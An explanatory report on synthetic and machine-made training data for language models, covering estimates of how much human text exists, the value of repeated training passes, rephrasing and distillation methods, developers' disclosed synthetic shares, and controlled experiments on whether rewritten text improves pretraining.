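# Synthetic and non-human training data: how much it has improved AI models, and whether the gains have a ceiling

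## What is synthetic training data, and why do developers want it?

Synthetic training data is AI training material produced by a model or another computer program rather than by people. The first large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learned almost entirely from human writing. Developers now add documents that a model has rewritten, a model's own answers graded by a checker, problems that models set for themselves, and simulator output. They want this material because the supply of good human text is finite and the largest training runs already use a sizeable part of it. They also want kinds of text that people seldom write, such as long step-by-step solutions with answers that a program can check.

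### How developers train a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that average between three quarters and four fifths of an English word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a document, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up spelling, grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these improve its predictions.

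The usual measure of error is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

so a model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero. No model gets there, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Developers measure loss on text that they held back from training, since a model can lower its loss on the training text simply by memorising it. When that happens, and the loss on unseen text starts to rise, the model is overfitting.

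Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, start from the standard formula, which takes its name from DeepMind's Chinchilla model:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers fit the other constants to experiments. The two exponents are nearly equal, so a developer with more computing power should enlarge the model and the dataset together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers therefore need more text as they spend more on compute.

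This long first stage is called pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained the larger model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. The company filtered out batches of auto-generated web text to reduce the risk of model collapse, the loss of quality that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models.

Next, post-training turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Test cases and fixed rules can grade attempts at tasks with a checkable result. For other tasks, the model itself grades attempts using a written rubric. DeepSeek then combined the specialists' skills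 through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others. Models wrote most of the text used in these later steps.

### How much human text there is

The most widely used estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues started with the size of Google's index, which is about 250 billion web pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a total of about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimated that between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to use, based on experiments in which other researchers trained models on filtered web text.

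Because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times, they then raised the estimate to an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They define exhaustion as the point when a single training run uses a dataset as large as that whole stock. The median date is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. It comes sooner if developers "overtrain" by training a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, which makes the model cheaper to run afterwards. Fivefold overtraining brings the date to 2027, and a hundredfold would have brought it to 2025.

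Such forecasts have changed before. The original 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected it to run out by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) explained that the estimate was then multiplied by five, because carefully filtered web pages turned out to train better models than curated books and papers, and again by two to five because of the evidence on rereading. The latest revision, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), moves the date earlier, with general-purpose public text plausibly running out before 2027. It still expects data as a whole to last until 2030, because developers can turn to images, audio, video and synthetic data. The earlier paper concluded that the existing stock of images and video was too small to prevent a shortage.

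Developers' published token counts give a sense of how close current models are to the limit. Tramel (2026), who collects these counts, lists about 30.5 trillion tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 28.5 trillion for Zhipu AI's GLM-5, compared with DeepSeek's 33 trillion. NVIDIA (2026) gives over 20 trillion for its small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The largest counts in Tramel's table, both from 2025, are 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.

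Thirty-three trillion tokens is about a ninth of the effective stock, which counts the same text more than once because models can train on it repeatedly. Based on Epoch's figures, the indexed web has roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct usable tokens, and 33 trillion is between a sixth and two thirds of that. The comparison is loose because the published counts also include images, repeated passages and text that models wrote.

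Token counts have also fallen behind their earlier trend. Epoch AI found that language-model datasets grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, datasets would have grown from Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens in April 2025 to more than 100 trillion a year later, and none of the 2026 figures above comes close. Good text may already be hard to find, or developers may have moved their compute to post-training, which needs far less human material. Epoch AI expected the move to post-training. Counts from open models can't show which explanation is right, because the makers of several leading closed models publish none.

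Paying people to write more would not close the gap. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, as a by-product of serving customers. This difference in cost explains much of the appeal of synthetic data, although it had a poor reputation at the time. Fortune (2024) listed it as a "less-reliable" fallback for when blogs and news articles ran out.

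### Reading the same text again

A developer can train a model on the same human text more than once before turning to machine-made text. Each full pass over a dataset is called an epoch, and until recently developers trained most large models for only one.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to find out what further passes are worth. Their formula converts repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

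D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

The constant R*, estimated at about 15, determines how quickly repeated text loses its value. With 10 trillion distinct tokens, four passes are worth about 37 trillion fresh tokens, nearly the full 40 trillion, while sixteen passes are worth about 105 trillion instead of 160 trillion. No number of passes is worth more than 160 trillion fresh tokens, sixteen times the original. In a direct test that agreed with the four-pass estimate, a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass on 178 billion tokens.

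The formula assumes that extra passes never do harm, and the fit left out most of the runs in which they did. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied this harm using only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, on the reasoning that spending on pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. With the standard recipe, too many passes or too many parameters made the loss rise.

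Much of the trouble came from the training settings. Weight decay, which discourages memorising by steadily pulling the parameters towards zero, needed to be up to 30 times stronger than usual. With that change, results kept improving as models got larger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) helped further. The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated best result of all these measures combined.

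Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, raised the useful number of passes further. The main change was a smaller batch size, which is the number of text sequences the algorithm averages over before each adjustment of the parameters. Smaller batches make the adjustments noisier, which seems to hinder memorising. Cutting documents into new sequences on every pass also helped, as did weight decay on the part of the network that represents individual tokens. The best stopping point rose from 8 passes to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens, and from 40 to 240 for a model a tenth of that size.

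Those passes are not each worth as much as a fresh dataset, and the experiments are tiny. DeepSeek's corpus is about 160,000 times the size of the one that Kim and colleagues mainly used, and their claim that the savings persist at scale is an extrapolation. Small batches are also slow, because the adjustments have to happen one after another. Min extrapolates that training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion distinct tokens would take more than 20 years. Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes a factor of up to five for repetition, so adding the full gains from rereading would count some of them twice. Repetition probably delays a shortage of text by a few years, but it gives the model no information that wasn't already in the text.

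### Where something new can enter

The same doubt applies to machine-made text. A model can only write what its training has made likely, and that text may not demonstrate the ability a developer wants to add. Epoch AI gives this as the main reason synthetic data might disappoint, but notes that developers can use more than the model's learned patterns to make the data. The methods are easiest to tell apart by what else they use.

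| Where something new enters | Usual name | An example |
|---|---|---|
| A source document | Rephrasing | NVIDIA had a Qwen3 model rewrite web pages under five different prompts and gained 2.1 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano, by Tramel's account. |
| A stronger model | Distillation | Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single small one, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. |
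| A verifier, meaning anything that grades an output | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable data led to trillions of tokens of generated training data for DeepSeek's R1, on an estimate that Epoch AI reports. |
| An opponent or a problem-setter | Self-play | DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, an early success that Villalobos and colleagues cite. |
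| A program or simulator | No settled name | DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to prove theorems purely from synthetic geometry data, another case from Villalobos and colleagues. |
| An instrument that records nature | Measurement or sensor data | DNA sequencers were on course to produce at least 2 million terabytes a year by 2025, in a forecast that Villalobos and colleagues quote. |

A sequencer's output records something real, so it is not strictly synthetic. This report includes it because no person wrote it and it can contain facts that appear in no human text.

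Real projects combine these sources. AlphaZero needed a program with the rules of the game to determine the winner, and DeepSeek trained specialist models using verifiers, then passed on what they had learned through distillation. The amount of new information also varies greatly. A unit test contributes a pass or a fail, while a rephrased article carries over everything in the original that the rewriting model did not garble. The table excludes models that write freely and then train on all their output, with no document, grader or instrument involved, because this adds no new information.

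### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who ask whether synthetic data has a ceiling may have any of three things in mind, and the answer is different for each.

They may mean that a particular recipe stops improving. This is common, and researchers can measure where it happens. Kim and colleagues estimated that their single models, with the stronger weight decay, would never get below a loss of 3.43 on 200 million tokens, however large the models became. An ensemble of small models had a lower limit of 3.34, and retuning its members reduced that to 3.27. The data had not changed, so the 3.43 limit came from the first recipe and was little evidence of how much more models could learn from the text. Until someone has tried another recipe, a flat curve in a paper on synthetic data could also reflect the limit of the recipe used.

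A limit in principle is a stronger claim. It means that no recipe, with any amount of compute, could get more out of a given source. Whether such a limit exists depends on the source. Rewriting every chemistry paper will not reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless the result follows from what the papers already contain. More generally, Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI models will need to learn from the real world, through observation and experiment, if they are to surpass human knowledge of it. A proof checker, by contrast, can keep grading new proofs for as long as a model can produce them.

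In the last sense, a ceiling is the point where gains may still continue but are no longer worth the money and time they take. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning method, used for a model called MAI-Thinking-1, sustains long "log-linear" improvement. This means that each further gain of the same size takes a fixed multiple of the compute used for the one before. If that multiple is ten, the third gain takes a hundred times as much compute as the first. The curve does not flatten when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but a budget runs out after a few steps. Min's 20-year training run is a ceiling of the same kind. Where such a ceiling lies depends on chip prices and on what a slightly better model is worth to its owner, so it can move from one year to the next without any discovery about data.

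## How much do today's leading models rely on machine-made data?

Among the developers that publish figures, the machine-made share of pretraining text ranges from zero to about 40%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make many of the most capable models, do not publish theirs. Post-training relies much more heavily on machine-made data, even at one developer that deliberately kept it out of pretraining.

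### What developers disclose

Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, was an early example of heavy reliance on synthetic data, which made up about 40% of its pretraining mix. Arcee, an American developer of open models, may have used a similar share for Trinity Large, which it trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. These tokens would make up about 40% of the mix if all of them were included.

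Poolside, which makes coding models, used much less. Synthetic data made up 13% of the pretraining mix for its Laguna XS.2, according to Abdin and McHardy (2026) in *The Messy Reality of Scale*. Poolside at first favoured quality over quantity, but as its training runs grew, it repeated the same good documents so often that its models stopped benefiting from them earlier than the team wanted. It then replaced some of the repeats with rewritten versions. Abdin, who leads Poolside's synthetic-data team, said this material complements human text by spelling out reasoning and planning that the original leaves implicit.

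Poolside's stock of synthetic text has since grown to 6 trillion tokens, but a developer may train on only a small part of what it generates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an extreme case. NVIDIA translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, mostly with Google's Gemma 4, producing about 2.83 trillion tokens. The training stage that strengthened Nemotron 3.5 Super in these languages used 100 billion tokens, of which only 10 billion were Indian-language text, some of it written by people. The model was therefore trained on less than 0.4% of the translated text.

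NVIDIA pretrained its largest model on 20 trillion tokens, about 46% of which were web text (49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the last 5 trillion; *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The web text includes both human pages that passed a quality filter and synthetic pages, so machine-made pages are only part of the 46%. Other categories also contain synthetic text, including questions and answers in the style of post-training data. NVIDIA had used similar material for the smaller models in the series. With *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it released 2.5 trillion tokens of new English web text, including fresh, rephrased and translated pages. With *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which it pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, it released synthetic datasets on formal logic, economics and programming concepts.

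NVIDIA (2026) gives the most detailed inventory of synthetic data in its model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which lists datasets individually, usually with the models that generated them. In the main list, the datasets with a stated size total about 1.6 trillion tokens, and more than 30 others have no stated size. Nearly all of the 1.6 trillion tokens came from other companies' models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

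The total also depends on what counts as synthetic. NVIDIA lists 428 billion tokens of code from web pages twice, once as text extracted with the help of a language model and once as synthetic data from Phi-4. Either label is defensible when a model cleans up a page by writing it out again, but the choice affects whether about a quarter of the 1.6 trillion tokens count as synthetic.

The synthetic share of training tokens also excludes training in which people wrote the text but a model supplied the target. NVIDIA trained both Nemotron 3.5 models for a trillion tokens to match the predictions of a larger model. For Lightning, the larger model gave probabilities for the 128 most likely next tokens at each position. The training objective gave a weight of 0.9 to matching those probabilities and 0.1 to predicting the actual next token.

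OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many tokens they pretrain their leading models on, or what share of those tokens is machine-written. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the official template's section on synthetic data does not require a percentage. The range of zero to 40% therefore comes mostly from developers behind the leaders, and the leaders' shares could fall inside or outside it.

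### Microsoft AI's counter-example

The best evidence that a strong model can do without synthetic pretraining text is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, released in June 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human writing and code. The company chose not to use text generated by language models and did not distil other companies' models. It then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same corpus, with more weight on mathematics, science and code.

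Microsoft AI presents this as a design principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them. The team accepts that distillation is faster, but believes that a model that imitates another is harder to steer and less robust, and so less suited to long reinforcement learning runs. NVIDIA found that some of the models that wrote its post-training data occasionally favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, a tendency that a model trained on the data could inherit. It filtered out the answers that matched a list of keywords and patterns.

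Microsoft AI worked to keep machine-written text out of its web corpus. It collected about 1.2 trillion pages with its own crawler, then removed about a third of them with filters for policy violations, adult content and blocked sites. It used its own detector of AI-written text and manual inspection to find sites with a lot of it, and dropped those sites entirely. About 190 billion pages remained after the team removed duplicates. The team also used no open training datasets.

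Language models still helped select the text. A model picked which sections of science pages to keep but could not add words, and a Qwen3 model graded web pages about code.

The exclusion is probably incomplete. Code makes up 55% of the pretraining mix, and most of it comes from public GitHub repositories up to June 2025, by which time many programmers were using AI assistants. Microsoft AI describes GitHub filters that catch files software tools generate automatically, but it mentions no detector for code that an AI assistant wrote.

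The mix also shows that human text is much scarcer in some subjects than in others. Microsoft AI had 8.1 trillion distinct tokens of general web text and used the equivalent of about half of them. It had another 8.1 trillion tokens of non-English text outside the specialist categories, and used 6%. But it had only 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, and went through them 5.3 times on average. Poolside responded to a similar shortage by rewriting its best documents, whereas Microsoft AI repeated its own, with a limit of eight passes through any dataset.

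The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. Microsoft AI measured both scores itself. NVIDIA reports a similar SWE-Bench Pro score, 51.78%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super. A model can evidently reach this level without synthetic pretraining text. Nemotron uses only 12 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as Microsoft's model, so synthetic data and distillation may help a model reach such a score with fewer active parameters, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

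Those scores also reflect a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the base model, before that training, is a better test of the pretraining text. Microsoft AI measured how well several base models predicted four sets of unseen text. Its own did better on all four than DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemma 4 and Kimi K2, which Moonshot pretrained partly on rephrased text. The lead over Kimi K2 in mathematics was tiny, at 0.3844 bits of error per byte against 0.3853. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 1.4 times as many parameters per token, did best on every set. Microsoft AI chose the tests, one of which was its own training code. A model trained on human writing may also be better at predicting human writing without being better at solving problems.

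After pretraining, MAI-Thinking-1 depended on machine-made data, as its competitors did. Microsoft AI began reinforcement learning with a model that had never trained on another model's worked reasoning, and that model learned to reason from its own graded attempts. When a run broke down or a better base model became available, the team trained the base model on roughly a million successful attempts from earlier runs and resumed reinforcement learning from there. Models also rewrote multiple-choice and proof questions into questions with checkable answers. To teach the model to use software tools, they generated more than 150 simulated environments, such as travel-booking systems, with over 130,000 tasks.

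### Why these reports cannot show how much progress is due to synthetic data

Developers change their data, model design and training methods together. Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, beat the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra on SWE-Bench Pro with about 4.6 times fewer active parameters. NVIDIA had distilled the larger model into the smaller one, trained the smaller one on 65 billion tokens of code repositories, pull requests and recorded agent sessions, and built a new post-training pipeline. The two scores do not show how much each step contributed.

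Changes unrelated to synthetic text can improve a model substantially. Microsoft AI tracks "efficiency gain", which is how many times more compute an older design would need to match a newer one. Between the second and fifth generations of its base model, changes to the model's design and training recipe produced a gain of about 1.7. An outsider who saw only the better model might have attributed the improvement to its training data.

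There may be no single percentage of a model's improvement that can be credited to synthetic data. Suppose a developer has used up its good human text, then doubles its compute and fills the larger dataset with rewritten pages. It needed the extra compute to train on those pages, but without the pages it would have used part of that compute to train again on old text, for smaller and smaller gains. Because the improvement needs both changes, the share credited to synthetic data depends on which change is counted first.

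Developers can measure the effect of a single dataset by adding it to a training run and keeping the rest the same. NVIDIA reports several such tests in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, each covering 100 billion tokens near the end of pretraining. Adding questions that a model wrote from Wikipedia articles raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 40.2% to 50.2%. Adding a collection of legal datasets raised the average score on LegalBench from 64.6% to 74.7%. Adding general questions and answers raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%, but raised the average mathematics score only from 87.6% to 87.9%.

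These are large effects for small amounts of data, but NVIDIA designed much of the data around the tests. It generated the general questions from the training portions of public benchmarks, leaving out the test portions, and one of the legal datasets has LegalBench in its name. Part of the gain probably comes from practice with the types of question on the tests. The legal collection also includes human-written regulations. In NVIDIA's work on Indian languages, scores rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but that training stage also combined synthetic and natural text, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* does not separate their effects.

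Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if it is too small. Microsoft AI once trained two models on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the share of text from each source. In small trials, and early in the large runs, models trained on the mix with more science text were better at predicting unseen science text. Midway through the large runs, the model trained on more code overtook the other and finished ahead, even on science. The team suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the losing mix and 0.3% of the winning one. Rewritten pages also repeat the content of their sources, so a benefit they show in a small experiment could shrink or reverse in a full-sized run.

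## Does rewritten or machine-written text improve pretraining?

Adding rewritten web pages to ordinary ones has improved pretraining in most controlled comparisons, but training on machine-written text alone usually has not. Reported reductions in the amount of training text needed range from about a third to nine tenths, depending heavily on the comparison. All of them come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

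### Two ways of making the text

In the older method, a model writes something new from a short prompt. Microsoft used it in 2023 for phi-1, a small coding model that learned partly from machine-written textbooks and exercises. The prompts varied details such as the topic, the audience and the names of functions to make the results differ. Microsoft published neither the data nor the prompts (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024, *Synthetic continued pretraining*). Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released an open equivalent called Cosmopedia in 2024. It contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the model Mixtral.

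*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports that early phi models with under 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times their size. But a model that writes training text has to supply the facts from memory, so its errors and gaps can pass into that text. Models that can do this well are also expensive to run.

The second method, rephrasing, starts from an existing page, so the writing model only has to change the form. WRAP (2024) used fairly small models to rewrite web pages in other styles and made pretraining more than three times as fast. NVIDIA did this on a much larger scale for its Nemotron-CC dataset, in which rewrites of the best pages alone total 1.5 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used prompts to turn pages into questions and answers, textbook-like passages, condensed versions, Wikipedia-style prose or lists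 of facts.

Here is an invented passage of the kind a web crawler might collect:

> I finally made it up to Hallin Dam on Sunday! It opened in 1962 and apparently holds 40 million cubic metres, and nearly all of it goes to the orchards down in the valley. It's a shame the café was shut.

A model asked to turn it into questions and answers might write:

> When did Hallin Dam open? It opened in 1962. How much water does it hold? About 40 million cubic metres. Where does most of the water go? It irrigates the orchards in the valley below. Which dam supplies the valley's orchards? Hallin Dam.

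The text no longer mentions the visitor's day out and contains only facts about the dam. The last question also goes in the opposite direction, from the orchards to the dam. This can matter because language models that learn "A is B" often fail to answer questions that start from B, which is called the reversal curse.

Both versions contain the same facts. If the visitor had the wrong year, the rewritten version has it too, and neither gives the engineer's name. The rewritten version also looks much more like a quiz, which makes its value harder to measure because many tests of language models are quizzes.

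### Rewritten text works best in a mix

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to compare rewritten and machine-written text with web text. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was not filtered for quality. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote some pages in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from the archive. The team trained models on each kind of text alone, or mixed with web pages so that it made up one third or two thirds of the total, and measured the models' loss on many kinds of human-written text.

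Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. A mix of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. The difference in loss is smaller than that speedup makes it sound. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so late in a run even a slightly better mix can need much less text to reach the same loss.

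The results for the larger budgets are also partly extrapolated. Kang and colleagues fitted curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4%. They then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as in their longest run. In a similar extrapolation to unlimited model and dataset size, the mix with one third Wikipedia-style text would have the lowest loss and Common Crawl alone the highest.

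Textbook-style text alone did notably worse than web text. The team interpreted this as the pattern that theories of model collapse predict, appearing after only one round of training on a model's output. But a model trained on a mix with one third textbook-style text overtook the web-only model after about 20 billion tokens, while a model with two thirds stayed behind. Textbook-style text seems to have been harmful mainly in large amounts, and the rewritten pages showed no sign of collapse.

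The team trained about 400 more models on finer mixes to find the best proportion of each type of text. The best proportion of Wikipedia-style text was close to 30% in runs of all sizes. For questions and answers, it was near 50% in the smallest runs and fell towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Poolside's 13% and Arcee's roughly 40% fall on either side of 30%, though both companies start from much better web text than an unfiltered archive.

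### What the baseline does to the result

The most widely advertised gain comes from BeyondWeb, a rephrasing system from DatologyAI, which made Arcee's synthetic text. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix that included BeyondWeb text. After 23.2 billion tokens, the model matched the score of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset. The claim of up to 7.7 times faster training comes from this comparison. Training was 2.7 times faster than with the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC.

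DatologyAI chose RedPajama because it has had little curation. But BeyondWeb rewrites carefully selected pages from another dataset, DCLM, so the 7.7 reflects both the rewriting and the choice of better pages. Repetition is a problem in the comparison with Cosmopedia, which has only about 27 billion tokens. The longest runs needed 400 billion synthetic tokens, so the model would have trained on Cosmopedia about 15 times.

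DatologyAI ran a set of smaller, more informative tests. It trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, keeping half of the data as good web text and varying the other half. The set-ups differed slightly, but the average scores on 14 benchmarks are nearly comparable.

| The other 10 billion tokens | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| The same good pages again | 45.5 |
| Ordinary web pages | 45.6 |
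| Fresh good pages | 46.2 |
| A model's continuations of the good pages | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the good pages | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
| Ordinary pages, rewritten | 48.6 |
| The same good pages, rewritten | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Training on rewritten versions of the good pages raised scores by 3.7 points over repeating the originals, while training on fresh pages raised them by only 0.7. This is surprising, since fresh pages contain more facts, and it suggests that a shortage of new text was not what limited these models. Rewriting may have helped by making the text easier to learn from or closer in form to the tests.

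### What to write, and which model should write it

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Hugging Face, compared many versions of the method under the same conditions. They generated over a trillion tokens and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, usually an even mix of rewritten and web text. Each model's score is its average across 12 benchmarks, and the scores are low because the models are small.

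The choice of prompt affected scores the most. DCLM, the best of the ordinary web datasets, scored 13.77. Pages rewritten as mathematical word problems with worked solutions scored 15.31, as tables 14.83, as lists of frequently asked questions 14.45, and as tutorials 14.30. Of the eight prompts from earlier work, only NVIDIA's question-and-answer prompt clearly beat DCLM, at 14.58. The Wikipedia-style prompt scored 13.14.

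These comparisons make rewriting look less effective than it was. The team rewrote pages from FineWeb, another web dataset, and the good pages in FineWeb scored only 11.82 without rewriting. Even rewriting with the Wikipedia-style prompt gained 1.3 points over that score. A developer could have gained slightly more by switching to DCLM without rewriting anything.

Using a larger model to write the training text did not help much. With the word-problem prompt, Google's Gemma 3 produced better training text at 1 billion parameters than at 27 billion (scores of 15.31 and 14.76). DatologyAI found only small gains beyond 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote better data than a smaller one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better. The three groups disagree about how large the writing model needs to be, which may depend on the prompt.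 In Hugging Face's tests, a complicated prompt that asked the model to plan before rewriting worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

A model that follows instructions perfectly can still produce worse training text. Alibaba's Qwen3 included both a problem and a solution in all 1,000 word-problem samples, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions. Yet models learned more from SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample, Qwen3 began 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same word. Niklaus and colleagues argue that models soon learn little more from such uniform text. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, which may explain part of its advantage.

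Rewriting made poor pages useful for training. Models trained on good FineWeb pages plus rewritten versions of the worst ones scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good pages alone. Rewritten good pages did better still, at 14.30. These results agree with DatologyAI's ranking and suggest that rewriting can increase the amount of usable text, since Epoch AI counts most of the web as too poor to train on.

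The team used these findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, which SmolLM2 generated in about 14,700 hours of processor time. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 hours with a 70-billion-parameter model. Models trained on FinePhrase scored higher than those trained on REWIRE.

### Learning from related documents

In all these experiments, an outside model writes the new text and may add knowledge from its own training. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) largely removes this possibility. Its model learns to write from the same web pages it trains on, in three steps.

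1. Software converts every document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then pairs documents whose numbers are similar. A research paper might be paired with a program that implements its idea. A small outside model does this matching.
2. The researchers take a model that has already trained on the pages and train it further to write the second document of each pair, given the first. One document can have several partners, so the model learns that many different texts could follow from it.
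3. The model receives random pages from the corpus and writes a related document for each. A new model then trains on the real and the synthetic documents together.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model gets no direct practice in relating one to another. The researchers explain the benefit by supposing that two related documents, d₁ and d₂, share an underlying concept c:

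P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc

To write the second document, the model has to work out which concepts the first could be about, then write something new about one of them. The formula is idealised, since nobody knows how real documents come about, but the samples fit it fairly well. For example, in the preprint *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on modifying blocks in Minecraft led to a forum question about removing them, and a text on carbon fixation in Antarctica led to one on Antarctic geography and survival.

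The researchers compared the method with repeating the real text 20 times and with training on a much larger amount of real text. All three runs in each comparison used the same number of training tokens. The scores are averages over six question-answering tests.

| Model and training length | Distinct real text | Score with repetition (%) | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text | Share of that gain |
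|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 47.66 | 2.32 | 5.54 | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 55.35 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 58.29 | 1.32 | 2.26 | 58% |

The paper's headline claim is that its method achieves up to 60% of the gain available from 20 times more unique data, but those two figures come from different rows of its results. Only the shortest runs were compared with training on 20 times more text, and there the method achieved 42% of the gain. For the longer runs, the researchers had 482 billion distinct tokens to compare against, about ten times as many as the synthetic method started from. This shortfall probably matters little, because they found in a smaller test that training on 200 billion tokens twice was about as good as training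 on 400 billion once.

The 58% is also less reliable because, on two of the six tests, the larger model gained more from synthetic text than from ten times as much real text, which suggests that chance variation is large compared with the gains. Synthetic text improved the model's predictions of ordinary web text by only 29% as much as more real text did, measured by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss.

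An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the shortest run and 6.5% of those from the largest model, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In one sample, the source was a review of San Diego coffee houses that complained about the espresso at Café Lestat. A rephrased version would have kept the complaint, but the synthetic document praised the café's "amazing" baristas.

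### Getting more from a small collection

A company may want a model to learn a few hundred internal documents, each of which states a fact only once. Yang, Band and colleagues tested this case with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Training an existing model further on the originals was ineffective. Training it on repeated paraphrases helped only a little, and each new batch added less.

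Their alternative, EntiGraph, has a model list the people, places and concepts in a document. The model then writes about how two or three of them relate in that document. A document with 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, and each can produce a different text. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million this way.

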